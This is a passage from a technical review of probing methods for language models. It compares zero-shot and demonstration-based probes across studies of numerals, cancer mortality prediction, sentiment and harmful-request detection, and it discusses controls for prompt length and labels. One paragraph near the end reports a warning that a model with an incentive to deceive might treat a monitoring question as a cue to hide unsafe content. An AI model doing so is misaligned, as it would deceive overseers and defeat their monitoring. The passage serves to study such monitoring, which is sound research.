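Yuchi and colleagues made only one of the four measurements in their study of numerals. They tested zero-shot probes on zero-shot states and compared the results with answers from one-shot prompts. They used 8,000 of their 11,200 pairs of numbers for training and 1,600 for testing. The table gives test accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 50.

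| Model | Answer after one demonstration | Zero-shot probe | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 |

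In every model, the probes were at least 28 points more accurate than the model's answers. This is good evidence that the models encode which number is larger when the prompt contains no other text.

The size of the gap is less informative, because the comparison changes both the prompt and the readout, and the demonstration clearly affected some of the answers. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the demonstration, Llama-2-7B switched its answers too. In both versions, it always chose the number in the same position as the demonstration's correct answer. Mistral-7B and one of the DeepSeek models showed the same tendency less strongly. Every model answered better when given up to five demonstrations, with the correct answer alternating between positions, but the smaller models were still near chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

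The probe also had more supervision, since it learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the model's prompt contained only one. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same training pairs, the models' average accuracy rose from 57.33% to 91.61%, compared with about 96% for the probes. This suggests that a single demonstration is a poor test of what a model could output. It does not show that the difference in labels explains the whole original gap, because fine-tuning changes the model and may teach it to compare numbers better.

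A closer comparison would take the answer from the zero-shot prompt too. Tillman and Mossing did this, using the same template for the probe and the model's zero-shot answer. They measured the answer by the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". For numerals, a researcher could compare the model's probabilities for the two numbers as continuations of the prompt. This would work even if a base model tends to write something else, but it would need a correction when one number has more tokens than the other.

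The phrase "intrinsic encoding" also needs some care, because the comparison probe read the last token of a prompt that had just asked which number was larger. Its success does not show that a model would compare two numbers in a text without being asked to. Yuchi and colleagues trained other probes to estimate each number's size from its own last token, but their template puts the words "Which is larger" before both numbers, so these states could depend on the question too.

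The best evidence from text without such a question comes from Yuchi and colleagues' tests on scientific papers. A probe on Mistral-7B estimated the size of numbers in the papers with a median error of about 19%, compared with 2.3% in the artificial prompts. They attribute the much lower error on the artificial prompts partly to the probes having fitted a very specific prompt format. They did not test comparisons in the papers, so we don't know whether the models compare numbers there.

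### Similar patients and the model's answers

The cancer study by Zhan and colleagues has a more complete set of controls. They tested an existing method of using similar patients as examples. They gave Qwen3-8B 14,164 discharge summaries from 11 groups of cancer patients at one medical centre in Boston. The patient died within 90 days in 2,282 of these cases (16.1%).

They divided each group into a pool that supplied examples and training data, a development set for exploratory work, and a test set for the final evaluation. The model had to answer POSITIVE for survival or NEGATIVE for death. Its risk score was the probability of NEGATIVE divided by the combined probability of the two answers. On the 5,666 test records, the mean AUROCs over the 11 cancers were:

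| Prompt | Mean AUROC of the model's answers (test set) |
|---|---|
| No examples, original wording | 0.828 |
| No examples, matched wording | 0.858 |
| Five random patients | 0.809 |
| Five similar patients | 0.818 |
| Five similar patients, outcomes shuffled among them | 0.825 |
| Five similar patients, stronger retriever | 0.836 |

The method's original zero-shot prompt was shorter than its few-shot prompt and did not explain what POSITIVE and NEGATIVE meant. Zhan and colleagues therefore made a matched zero-shot prompt by taking the part of the few-shot prompt about the target patient and deleting only two references to previous examples. The new wording alone raised the mean AUROC by 0.030. Using similar patients as examples lowered the mean AUROC by 0.040 compared with the matched prompt, but seemed to lower it by only 0.010 compared with the original. A study that used the original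 prompt as its control would therefore have underestimated the loss caused by the examples.

Zhan and colleagues based their conclusions on pooled differences, which give more weight to cancers with more precise results. In these pooled results, examples of similar patients lowered the AUROC by 0.034 relative to the matched prompt, and examples of random patients lowered it by 0.043. A stronger retriever reduced the loss to 0.019. Examples also lowered the AUROC with Qwen3-32B, though by a smaller 0.022 for similar patients and 0.013 for random ones.

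Shuffling the outcomes among the five similar patients tested whether the model used the link between each note and its outcome. It made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test. For 48% of the test records, all five similar patients had the same outcome, so shuffling did not change those prompts.

In another control, run only on the development set, Zhan and colleagues replaced the similar patients with random ones but kept the same number of deaths. The AUROC was 0.019 higher with the random patients. So once the number of deaths was the same, similar notes in the prompt gave no benefit and may have done some harm.

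### How the deaths on display affected the answers

To see what the examples did to the answers, Zhan and colleagues compared each patient's few-shot and zero-shot answers. They expressed both as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of NEGATIVE divided by the probability of POSITIVE, and fitted this regression within each cancer:

z_few = β_0 + β_zero z_zero + β_d d + ε.

Here z_few and z_zero are the log-odds with and without examples, d is the number of deaths among the five examples, and ε is whatever the other terms do not explain. They standardised all the variables, so each coefficient gives the change in standard deviations. If the examples had left the model's reading of the target note alone, β_zero would be 1 and β_d would be 0. The test-set results were quite different:

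| Examples | Weight of the zero-shot reading | Weight of the number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Five random patients | 0.775 | 0.173 |
| Five similar patients | 0.547 | 0.428 |
| Five similar patients, outcomes shuffled | 0.543 | 0.441 |

The model's answers depended more on the number of deaths shown in the prompt than on the target note. Shuffling the outcomes barely changed the results, as expected if the count mattered more than which patient had died.

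The evidence is clearest for random patients, because their outcomes had nothing to do with the target patient, yet more deaths among them moved the model's answer towards death. With similar patients, the number of deaths is related to the target's risk, so some of its weight may reflect sensible use of that information. It could also reflect aspects of the target note that the zero-shot answer captured poorly. The weights for random and similar patients are not directly comparable, because the number of deaths is distributed differently in the two groups.

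This would explain why both kinds of example made the ranking worse. The neighbours' outcomes predicted the target's risk much less well than the model's zero-shot answer did. Using similar patients as examples partly replaced that answer with a weaker signal, and using random patients partly replaced it with noise. Zhan and colleagues formed this explanation after looking at the development data, and most of the regression results are associations, so it is plausible but not established.

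### Hidden states with and without the examples

Zhan and colleagues compared hidden states only on the development set of 3,682 records. They trained each probe on the same 4,470 records from the pool and read the final layer at the last token of the prompt. They compared the probes with the model's answers and with the answer direction, the difference between the model's output weights for NEGATIVE and POSITIVE. Projecting a state onto this direction approximates the answer the model is about to give.

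| Readout | No examples, matched wording | Five similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 0.846 | 0.795 |
| Answer direction | 0.846 | 0.811 |
| Zero-shot probe | 0.860 | 0.755 |
| Few-shot probe | Not reported | 0.845 |

Adding the examples lowered the answers' mean AUROC over the 11 cancers by 0.051, but the few-shot probe's mean AUROC was only 0.015 below the zero-shot probe's (95% interval 0.003 to 0.028). The probe's loss was therefore probably real. The interval would just fit inside the margin of 0.03, although Zhan and colleagues did not set that margin for this comparison. The estimated loss may also be slightly too large, because they chose the regularisation strength using zero-shot states and kept it for the few-shot probe.

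The zero-shot probe's AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.755 when it was applied to few-shot states, below that of the model's own few-shot answers. Transferred probes at layers 24 to 32 did somewhat better, at 0.79 to 0.80. So the outcome could still be read from the few-shot states, but the zero-shot probe's direction was no longer a good way to read it.

Zhan and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with a change in the readout direction rather than a loss of information that a linear probe could use. That is reasonable, but the examples were different for each patient, so they could also have added variation along the zero-shot probe's direction, as in the calculation above. And the few-shot probe may not have recovered the same information as the zero-shot probe.

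### Why the few-shot score can't be credited to the note

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the few-shot probe's AUROC of 0.845 cannot be attributed to the target note alone. The few-shot state also contains information about the examples and their outcomes, which helps predict the target's outcome. On the development set, the share of deaths among the five neighbours predicted the target's outcome with a mean AUROC of 0.729, without the language model.

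This information was probably available to the probe. The model's few-shot answers followed the number of deaths shown, and they correlated at 0.983 with the projection of the few-shot state onto the answer direction. The number of deaths must therefore have affected the state along a direction that a linear probe could use. Zhan and colleagues ran the regression on the model's answers, not on the probe's scores, so it does not show whether the few-shot probe used this information. An obvious next step would be to run the same regression on the probe's scores.

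How much could the neighbours' outcomes have contributed? Suppose the few-shot state contained two signals, one from the note and one from the neighbours' outcomes. As a rough approximation, assume that both follow the normal model above and are independent among patients with the same outcome. The squares of their Δ/s values then add up in the best linear combination, which gives

[Φ⁻¹(0.845)]² = [Φ⁻¹(A)]² + [Φ⁻¹(0.729)]²,

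where A is the AUROC of the signal from the note. Solving this gives A ≈ 0.79. So a few-shot probe could reach 0.845 with a reading of the note that was worth only 0.79 by itself, well below the 0.860 of the zero-shot probe. It could also reach 0.845 by reading the note well and ignoring the neighbours. The truth may well be in between, since similar patients' outcomes probably repeat some of what is already in the note.

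The total score can't distinguish these possibilities. Demonstrations can weaken one source of information and add another, so a confound can be present even when the probe's score doesn't rise. Here the score fell slightly with demonstrations, and the confound remained.

The few-shot probe's score on zero-shot states is not reported. A score close to 0.845 would mean that the probe's direction predicts well from the target note alone, since zero-shot prompts contain no neighbours. A low score would leave both explanations open.

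The zero-shot probe avoids this problem because its prompt contained no other patient's outcome. On the test set, Zhan and colleagues used a probe trained on 8,126 records, and its pooled lead over the model's zero-shot answers was 0.011 (interval 0.004 to 0.017). This small lead can be credited to a better readout of the same state. On the development set, the probe kept its AUROC of 0.860 after Zhan and colleagues removed the answer direction from the states, so it did more than rescale the model's answer.

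### The control for length

Adding five examples also lengthened the average development-set prompt from about 2,700 to about 16,000 tokens. Language models tend to use long prompts less reliably, so the losses in the model's answers may come partly from length. Using random patients as the examples can't rule this out, because their notes make the prompt much longer too.

Zhan and colleagues have some indirect evidence. When they replaced every note with a short summary, a prompt with five examples had only about 2,500 tokens, and the test-set loss from similar patients shrank from 0.034 to 0.007. This result fits the idea that prompt length causes the loss, but it also fits the idea that the deaths in the examples interfere with the model's assessment of the target patient, since a summary may make that patient's condition easier to weigh against them.

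They did not run a zero-shot control with the prompt lengthened by text that contains no patient outcomes, which would be similar to the random-text control. If the model's AUROC fell as far with 16,000 tokens of such text as it did with five patients, length would be enough to explain the loss. Applying the zero-shot probe to the same prompts would also show how much of the probe's drop from 0.860 to 0.755 came from length alone.

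## Why a zero-shot probe can miss a property

A good zero-shot score shows that a probe can decode the property without demonstrations. To conclude from a poor score that the model does not encode the property, we have to assume that a zero-shot probe would find any property of the text that the model encodes. This assumption can fail in several ways.

The model may not compute the property unless the prompt calls for it. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and representing the sentiment of a restaurant review probably helps with that, while representing whether the review mentions more dishes than people probably doesn't. A model might answer the question about dishes and people correctly when asked, but training does little to make it compute the answer when the prompt doesn't ask.

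The information may also be at other tokens. At the final full stop of a bare text, the model is predicting how the document continues, and the sentiment may remain at words such as "cold" and "apologised". Even the right token may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't use, as in the earlier example where wording and irony together determined the sentiment.

Finally, the signal may be linear but weak. Suppose the property moves the hidden state by ±0.1 along some direction. To be about 95% confident, a probe needs w · h = ±3, which takes a weight of 30 along that direction. If the property moved the state by ±1, a weight of 3 would be enough. The usual penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is 100 times as large for the weak signal. With few labelled texts, a probe that gives the signal little weight may have a lower total loss.

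### Zero-shot states that serve many tasks

*Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's zero-shot hidden state mixes information for many possible tasks. Given "Donald Trump, label:", for example, a model may answer "President" when the researcher wanted "Male". On this account, demonstrations help by removing information the intended task does not need.

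The experiments covered six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the most likely token in the model's whole vocabulary. The table shows Llama 3.2-1B's accuracy in percent on the film-review dataset SST-2 and its average over six classification datasets.

| Prompt | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, template only | 4.49 | 0.98 |
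| Zero-shot with an instruction | 22.27 | 13.31 |
| Zero-shot with an instruction that names the labels | 48.83 | 24.09 |
| Eight demonstrations | 87.40 | 71.03 |

The near-zero scores are partly due to this strict scoring. A model that continues "sentiment:" with some other word scores zero even if it would rank "positive" and "negative" correctly.

To find out what the zero-shot state contained, Cho and colleagues inserted a filter at the last token of one layer. Leaving out a constant term, it replaces the state h with

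h W_enc W_dec.

In this model, h has 2,048 numbers. W_enc reduces them to r numbers, and W_dec expands those back to 2,048. The researchers trained the filter on 2,048 labelled zero-shot prompts while the rest of the model stayed frozen. They also stopped the last token from attending to earlier tokens after the filter, so the model's answer depended only on the filter's output. Even with r = 2, the filter substantially raised accuracy on SST-2.

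Cho and colleagues also took a filter trained to produce "positive" and "negative" and retrained it to produce "A" and "B" instead. Retraining only W_dec gave 84% accuracy, close to the 88% from retraining both W_dec and W_enc, while retraining only W_enc gave 0%. So W_enc mostly selects the sentiment information, and W_dec turns it into particular label words.

The filter cannot add information about a review, so the sentiment must already have been in the zero-shot state, even though the model seems unable to do the task without demonstrations. The sentiment also survives when a linear map compresses that state to a few numbers. A linear probe would probably have found it too, so these results may not count against zero-shot probes. However, the layers after the filter are nonlinear and may have helped extract the sentiment.

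The plots of layer 13 support this reading. Positive and negative SST-2 sentences separated along the third-largest direction of variation in the states without demonstrations, and along the largest with four demonstrations. A method that uses only the largest direction would miss the sentiment in the zero-shot states, while a probe trained on labels could still find it.

Cho and colleagues then took filters trained on zero-shot states and applied them to states from prompts with demonstrations. They measured

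‖Cov(H W_enc W_dec)‖ / ‖Cov(H)‖,

where H is the set of states and ‖·‖ is the total variance. This ratio compares the variation after the filter with the variation before it. In the middle and late layers it rose with the number of demonstrations, and it levelled off at about the same point as accuracy. Demonstrations therefore move the states towards the same subspace that the filter found without them. This makes the relevant signal a larger part of the state, which should help a probe with few labels.

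The attention heads that contribute to this shift are mostly different from those that copy labels. In Llama 3.2-1B, disabling the heads that contribute to the shift lowered average eight-shot accuracy from 71.0% to 55.0%. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered it to 67.3%. In the head examined most closely, the last token attended almost only to the target text. This suggests that demonstrations can change how the last token draws information from the target text, as well as supply labels to copy. However, the demonstrations have already affected the target text's states by then.

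The account doesn't cover every task. When the model had to name a country's capital, no filter improved on the zero-shot baseline. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the one-to-one match between countries and capitals, which leaves a filter nothing to discard. A filter did help when the model had to name a person's profession, a task where many people have the same profession.

### A readable property and a wrong answer

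Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, tested more directly whether demonstrations make labels easier for a probe to read. For two labels A and B, they define the separability S(u) of the hidden states along a direction u as the share of texts on the correct side of the boundary

u · h = 0.

When the model chooses between A and B, it uses one direction, the difference E_A − E_B between its output weights for the two label tokens. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the largest S(u) over all directions, but it can be much lower. If positive and negative reviews differ only along a direction perpendicular to E_A − E_B, a probe could separate them perfectly even though the model can only guess.

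To estimate the largest S(u) in practice, Yang and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on half of the last-token states and tested them on the other half, using seven models and six datasets. In Llama2-70B, eight demonstrations raised the model's own accuracy by about 80 percentage points but raised separability only slightly. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 also changed separability very little. Instead, the direction that separated the labels and the direction the model used to answer became more closely aligned.

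The best evidence here for the premise comes from familiar text-classification tasks, where a model can fail completely at giving the expected answer while a zero-shot probe does nearly as well as a few-shot one. But the zero-shot prompts added wording to the texts. The SST-2 template, for instance, ended with "Sentiment:", which names the property.

Kirsanov and colleagues found a larger benefit from prompting in their emotion task. Their plainest template ended with "Category:", which does not mention emotion. From about layer 8 onwards, an instruction listing the five emotions made them easier to separate at the last token. Demonstrations made them easier still to separate, even when there were too few for the model to answer as accurately as it did with the instruction. With five demonstrations, the model's accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples, while separability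 hardly changed.

The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. Once a classifier separates the classes, its accuracy cannot rise further, but the measure Kirsanov and colleagues used can still improve. That measure is roughly the number of classes a linear classifier can separate per dimension. A probe trained on thousands of texts might score equally well on states with and without demonstrations, while one trained on 50 might do much better with them. Neither paper tests this, but studies that replace demonstrations with a question vary the number of labeled training texts.

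### Adding a question instead of demonstrations

Amini and Ciaramita (2023) used an early version of this method in *In-Context Probing* to build accurate classifiers rather than to study what models encode. The answers of instruction-following FLAN-T5 models were very sensitive to small changes in wording, so Amini and Ciaramita trained a probe on the hidden states of the instruction and input together, with no demonstrations in the prompt.

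With the 11-billion-parameter model and 200 training examples, the probes did at least as well as fine-tuning on all three tasks. For example, their mean F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for detecting hateful tweets was 72.95, compared with 71.0 for fine-tuning. The probes had about 10,000 trainable weights, while fine-tuning adjusted all 11 billion.

Amini and Ciaramita also removed the instruction and probed the input alone. The probe then needed 80 labelled examples instead of 40 to match the model's own answers on whether two medical questions mean the same thing. For classifying hateful tweets and checking climate claims against evidence, 40 were enough with or without the instruction. The climate task also compares two texts, so that feature alone doesn't explain why the instruction helped with the medical questions. A researcher who stopped at 40 labels would have underestimated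 how well a probe could do on the medical questions without the instruction.

Adding a question to the passage likewise helped Tillman and Mossing's probes most when labels were scarce. With enough labels, a probe trained on the passage without a question could still outperform the model's own answers. So the unprompted states contained the relevant information, but the probe needed more examples to find it.

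They also tried probing the whole passage instead of only its last token. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each hidden state as a large set of mostly inactive features, and took each feature's highest value across all tokens. With plenty of labels, a probe on these values did about as well as the probe with a question, even though the model had no instruction about what to look for. This suggests that much of the information was already at the passage's own tokens, and that the question helped gather it at the last one. Film-review sentiment was an exception, as probes on the last token did better there when labels were scarce.

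The two kinds of probe could still rely on different information, and Tillman and Mossing leave open whether the probes share a representation. A question might make the model compute something new from knowledge stored in its weights, but Tillman and Mossing take the similar scores as a sign that such knowledge may add little to monitoring.

Tillman and Mossing found that labelled examples didn't improve the model's answers in their few-shot baseline. They suggest that the examples may have contained little useful information or made the prompts too long, since many of the moderation passages ran to hundreds of tokens. The probes' prompts never included these examples, so the result doesn't show that examples would fail to help a probe.

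*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) extended the comparison to three open models and 13 benchmarks of malicious and harmless requests. Each probe was trained on all but one benchmark and tested on the one left out. Asking the model to classify the request as malicious or benign raised the mean AUROC by 0.038 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.032 in Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.006 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the unprompted probe had little room to improve. The gains were largest where the unprompted probe was weakest, as on two benchmarks in Llama, where the prompt raised the AUROC from about 0.80 to 0.91.

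In Gemma, part of the problem was the readout position. David and Fomin computed a direction by subtracting the average harmless state from the average malicious one, leaving out one source of attacks. They then tested how well the direction detected attacks from that source. The AUROC was 0.74 at the end of the request and about 0.93 once any text followed it, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean. Since that fact had nothing to do with the task, reading the state a few tokens later must itself have helped. A trained probe was less affected, with a mean AUROC of about 0.92 at the end of the request.

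In all these experiments, the unprompted probe lost some accuracy or needed more labels. None found a property that a probe could read easily with a prompt but only at chance without one. But sentiment, topic and harmfulness help predict ordinary text, so a model probably learns to encode them with or without a prompt. That assumption is less safe for unusual properties, such as whether a review mentions more dishes than people.

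Before treating a poor zero-shot score as evidence that the model doesn't represent a property, a researcher should train the probe on more labels, test other tokens and layers, and try adding a question about the property after the text. A nonlinear probe can also help, provided that control tasks show it isn't just memorising.

### Ability and unprompted encoding

A prompted probe can show that a model is able to work out a property from the text in a certain context. The context is then a legitimate part of the method, much as a question is part of an exam. It is a different claim that the model encodes the property whenever it reads such a text, whether or not anything asks for it. The design determines which claim a good score supports:

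| Prompt | Readout position | Claim supported by a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare text | Last token of the text | The model encodes the property unprompted |
| Text, then a question | Last token of the text | The same, because the question cannot affect earlier tokens |
| Text, then a question | Last token of the prompt | The model can work out the property when asked |
| Question, then the text | Last token of the text | The model encodes the property when told what to look for |
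| Fixed demonstrations, then the text | Last token of the prompt | The model can work out the property after these demonstrations |
| Retrieved demonstrations, then the text | Last token of the prompt | Neither claim without further controls |

When a question follows the text, a single run of a causal model is enough to test for the property both before and after the question, because activations at the text's tokens can't depend on later tokens. If a probe succeeds at the end of the prompt but fails at the end of the text, the model may have computed the property only when asked. It may instead have gathered information that was already at earlier tokens of the text, so those need probing too.

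Fixed demonstrations can support a claim about ability because they carry no information about any particular target text's label. Two labelled restaurant reviews, for example, can show the model that the task is to classify sentiment as "positive" or "negative", but they give no information about whether the next customer enjoyed the soup. This holds only if every target text gets the same demonstrations in the same order and no target text is among them.

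If the few-shot probe outscores the zero-shot probe when the prompt uses a fixed set of examples, the gain doesn't come from leaked labels, but the higher score doesn't measure what the model encodes without those examples. Repeating the experiment with several fixed sets of examples would show how much the gain depends on which examples are used.

The more information a prompt gives about a task, the less a good score implies about what the model could do without the prompt. When demonstrations follow an invented labelling rule, the model can learn the rule from them. A probe's success may therefore show only that the model can learn and apply the rule after seeing eight examples, not that it already had the concept.

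For monitoring, Tillman and Mossing recommend probing with a question when there is enough compute, because such probes need fewer labels and generalise well. But they warn that a model with an incentive to deceive might treat the question as a cue to hide unsafe content. A probe on hidden states computed without the question gives no such cue, but it only works if the model encodes the property without the question.

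## Controls for the length, labels and content of demonstrations

Removing the demonstrations from a prompt shortens it and eliminates both the label words and any resemblance between the demonstrations and the target text. If the probe's score changes, the zero-shot control alone can't show which of these changes were responsible. Other controls change less at a time, though few change only one thing.

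| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random text of equal length | The examples and their labels | The length, plus any disturbance from the nonsense |
| Scrambled demonstrations | Word order, and which text has which label | The length, the vocabulary and the number of each label |
| Random instead of similar examples | Any link between the examples and the target text | The task, the format and roughly the length |
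| Random examples with the same label counts | The resemblance to the target text | The label counts, which may predict the target's label |
| Labels shuffled within the prompt | Which text has which label | The label counts and the example texts |
| Demonstrations without the target text | Everything from the target text | Whatever the demonstrations reveal about its label |
| A fresh random draw for each target text | Reliance on one particular set of examples | The task and format, plus variation between draws |

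### Early tests with irrelevant prefixes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed a probe that needs no labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and looked for a direction that gave the two statements confident probabilities adding up to 1. To test the probe, they started the prompt with seven questions that had wrong or absurd answers, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon.

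With this prefix, the accuracy of the answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy changed little, from 82.1% to 83.8%, as did that of an ordinary logistic probe trained on labels, from 89.8% to 90.1%.

Burns and colleagues got similar results with correct answers in the prefix, so they call it ambiguous whether the model imitated the false answers while still encoding the true ones. On film reviews, the prefix made "positive" and "negative" less likely and irrelevant words and numbers more likely. This looks more like confusion about the task than a switch to false answers. The prefix hardly affected most of the other models. The experiment does show that a prefix can disrupt a model's answers without making the property harder to decode.

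The unsupervised probe's steady score is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it first seemed. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the probe's training objective equally well, and found that the probe can detect other prominent features of a prompt instead of knowledge. This criticism doesn't apply to the logistic probe, which learned from labels.

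Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that text placed before a name can worsen a probe's predictions. They trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict where a place is, or the date of a person's death, a work's release or a news headline, from the hidden state at the last token of its name. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe explained 91% of the variance in world locations. Asking for the fact before giving the name made little or no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably worse.

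Ten random tokens add little length to a prompt, so length probably doesn't explain the drop in probe performance. The tokens may instead have interfered with how the model processed the name. Gurnee and Tegmark also drew new tokens for every name, which added variation unrelated to location. Repeating the test with the same ten tokens before every name would remove that variation, and any remaining drop would have to come from the tokens' effect on how the model processes the name.

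### Random text of the same length

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) used random text to estimate how much of the change in a hidden state comes from length. The study covers 12 models and two tasks in Ukrainian, sorting news texts into seven topics and predicting the outcome of court cases. The few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones.

On the news texts, Ovcharov measured the shift in the hidden state at the position where the model gives its answer:

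shift = 1 − cos(h_zero, h_few),

where h_zero and h_few are the states without and with demonstrations. The shift is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. Ovcharov then replaced the demonstrations with random tokens of the same total length and measured the shift again. The "content delta" is the shift from demonstrations minus the shift from random text.

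Dividing the random-text shift by the total gives the share that this method assigns to length:

| Model | Total shift | Shift from random text | Content delta | Length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 0.116 | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% |
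| Nemotron 8B | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 20% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% |
| Granite 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% |

The paper's abstract gives the share due to length as 40–79%, but only three of the 12 models are in that range, and the other nine are below it. Length can have a large effect, as in Llama 3.3 70B, but in most of these models the random text moved the state much less than the demonstrations did.

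The shares of the shift attributed to length and content are also rough, because cosine distances aren't additive. Suppose the extra length turns the state by 30 degrees and the content turns it by another 30 degrees in the same direction. The total shift is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5 and the random-text shift is 1 − cos 30° = 0.134, so only 27% of the shift is attributed to length although both turns were equal. If random text and demonstrations each turn the state by 30 degrees in opposite directions, their shifts are equal and the content delta is zero, even though the two states are 60 degrees apart. Measuring the distance between the few-shot and random-text states directly would avoid this second problem.

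Ovcharov's main conclusion is that models with a larger content delta tended to gain more accuracy on news texts from demonstrations. The rank correlation was 0.65 across the ten models with valid answers. Ovcharov contrasts this with a correlation of 0.20 for the total shift and calls the result a reversal, but both correlations are positive, and only the 0.65 is a rank correlation. The figures for the individual models give a rank correlation of about 0.41 for the total shift. The content delta correlates more strongly with the gain, but with only ten models the difference is weak evidence.

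The study trains no probes, and it measures how far hidden states move, not whether they move along a direction that a probe would use. To apply the random-text control, a probing study would need to record a third set of states for the same target texts, train a new probe on them, and also test the unchanged zero-shot probe on them. If the zero-shot probe's performance drops as much after random text as after demonstrations, the content of the demonstrations isn't needed to explain the drop. A drop that occurs only after demonstrations is better evidence that their content matters.

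Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from demonstrations in more than meaning, for example in its syntax and in how predictable its tokens are. Gurnee and Tegmark's results suggest that these differences can matter even with very little text. Coherent but irrelevant text is a useful alternative. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing false correlations, then replaced it with generic instructions of about the same length. The generic instructions changed the models' internal features less, or less consistently, so added length alone could not explain the reminder's effect. For restaurant reviews, the equivalent might be an encyclopedia passage about bridges. If random tokens and the passage affect the probe similarly, an effect of length becomes more plausible.

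### Scrambled demonstrations

Scrambling the words of the demonstrations keeps the length and vocabulary the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task with five Pythia models. They gave each model a sequence such as A B C D A B, which it had to continue with C. The sequence appeared alone, after two demonstrations of copying, or after the same demonstration tokens in scrambled order. The table gives the models' mean accuracy over six sets of test sequences, which differed in how common their words were.

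| Model | No prefix | Scrambled demonstrations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 16% | 27% | 27% |
| Pythia-160m | 51% | 54% | 71% |
| Pythia-410m | 75% | 49% | 92% |
| Pythia-1b | 83% | 45% | 89% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 79% | 59% | 97% |

In Pythia-1b, real demonstrations beat scrambled ones by about 45 points but beat having no prefix by only 6. Most of the 45-point gap is there because the scrambled prefix made the model perform worse than it did with no prefix. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, the scrambled control can't separate the benefit of coherent demonstrations from the harm of scrambling them. In the smallest model, the scrambled prefix helped as much as the real demonstrations, so the gain there did not depend on their structure.

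These figures are for the models' answers, but the same ambiguity would affect a probe. A few-shot probe that beats a scrambled-prompt probe may have gained from the demonstrations, or the scrambled prompt may have damaged the encoding of the target text. Telling these two explanations apart requires the zero-shot score.

Scrambled demonstrations also keep their vocabulary, so a prompt full of words like "delicious" and "loved" still shows that its examples are mostly positive. If the examples are retrieved for each target text, a probe could use those words to predict the target's label. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the same sentences. When one of two models received scrambled sentences, the similarity between their representations fell from 0.47 to 0.22. In the first layer, it was nearly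 as high as with intact sentences, which suggests that early layers mainly represent which words are present. Random text drawn without regard to the target removes this vocabulary cue as well.

### Regressing out prompt length

When researchers can't make all the prompts the same length, they can try to remove the effect of length from the hidden states afterwards. Di Cicco (2026) did this for 444 programming tasks in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. The probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the code that Qwen3-4B was about to write would pass its tests. The code passed for 178 of the tasks.

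For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to its relationship with prompt length and subtracted the prediction:

h′_k = h_k − (a_k + b_k n),

where h_k is the k-th number in the state, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and a_k and b_k come from the training tasks only. Fitting them on all the tasks would have let information from the test set into training. The probe's AUROC was 0.881 before this correction and 0.842 after it, while a classifier that received only the prompt length scored 0.657.

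The correction removes only linear effects, so a number that depends on the square or logarithm of length can still carry information about length. Di Cicco partly addressed this by training three kinds of nonlinear classifier on length alone, none of which scored above 0.657. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study, because a probe that relied only on length should not do much better than the best classifier given length directly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) used a somewhat richer baseline for its probes of AI agents, a classifier given the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns the agent had taken.

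Regressing out length can also remove part of the model's encoding of difficulty if longer programming tasks tend to be harder. The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 therefore doesn't measure how much the original probe relied on length itself.

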